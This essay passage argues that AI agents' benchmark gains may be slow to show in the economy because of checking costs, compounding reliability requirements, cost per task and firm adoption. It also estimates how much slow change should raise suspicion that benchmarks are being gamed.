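Critics ask why the economy has changed so little if agents are so much better. Sutskever's doubts in 2025 began from this gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence that it is. Hong and colleagues list training towards benchmarks as one possible reason. But real gains can also take a long time to affect the economy.

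One reason is that unreliable work has to be checked. Suppose a task takes a person t hours and checking the agent's version takes c hours. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes every failure from the beginning, the average time is

c + (1 − p)t

If a person checks all of an agent's work and redoes the tasks it fails, the agent saves time only when its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a two-hour task that takes half an hour to check, the agent has to succeed more than 25% of the time. An improvement from 2.5% to 15.8%, as on the Remote Labor Index, would be real but would still save no time on such a task. At 50% the person would save an average of half an hour per task, and at 80% more than an hour.

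When a task has many requirements, small gains in reliability on each one can greatly raise the chance of meeting them all. If an agent meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in only 36% of attempts. At 99%, it meets all of them in 82%. Most of the economic benefit may therefore come late, after years in which benchmark scores rose but customers noticed little improvement.

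A much better agent can still cost more than its work is worth. The average project in the Remote Labor Index was worth $600. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, not counting the cost of paying someone to find the acceptable ones. The real cost was lower because Fable 5 didn't always spend that much. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

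Firms take time to adopt an agent even when it is cheap and reliable enough to use. They have to give it access to the right files, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and reorganise work around it. A new model that scores ten points higher on a benchmark does little to speed up these steps.

We would therefore expect slow economic change for a while whether or not the gains are real. Suppose the chance of seeing so little change by now is 95% if the gains come mostly from gaming the benchmarks and 70% if they are mostly real. Someone who began with even odds should then raise their estimate of the chance of gaming only from 50% to 58%.

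Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Some customers may be experimenting, or buying because of benchmark results. If they kept paying after trying the agents on their own tasks, that would be better evidence that the agents do useful work.
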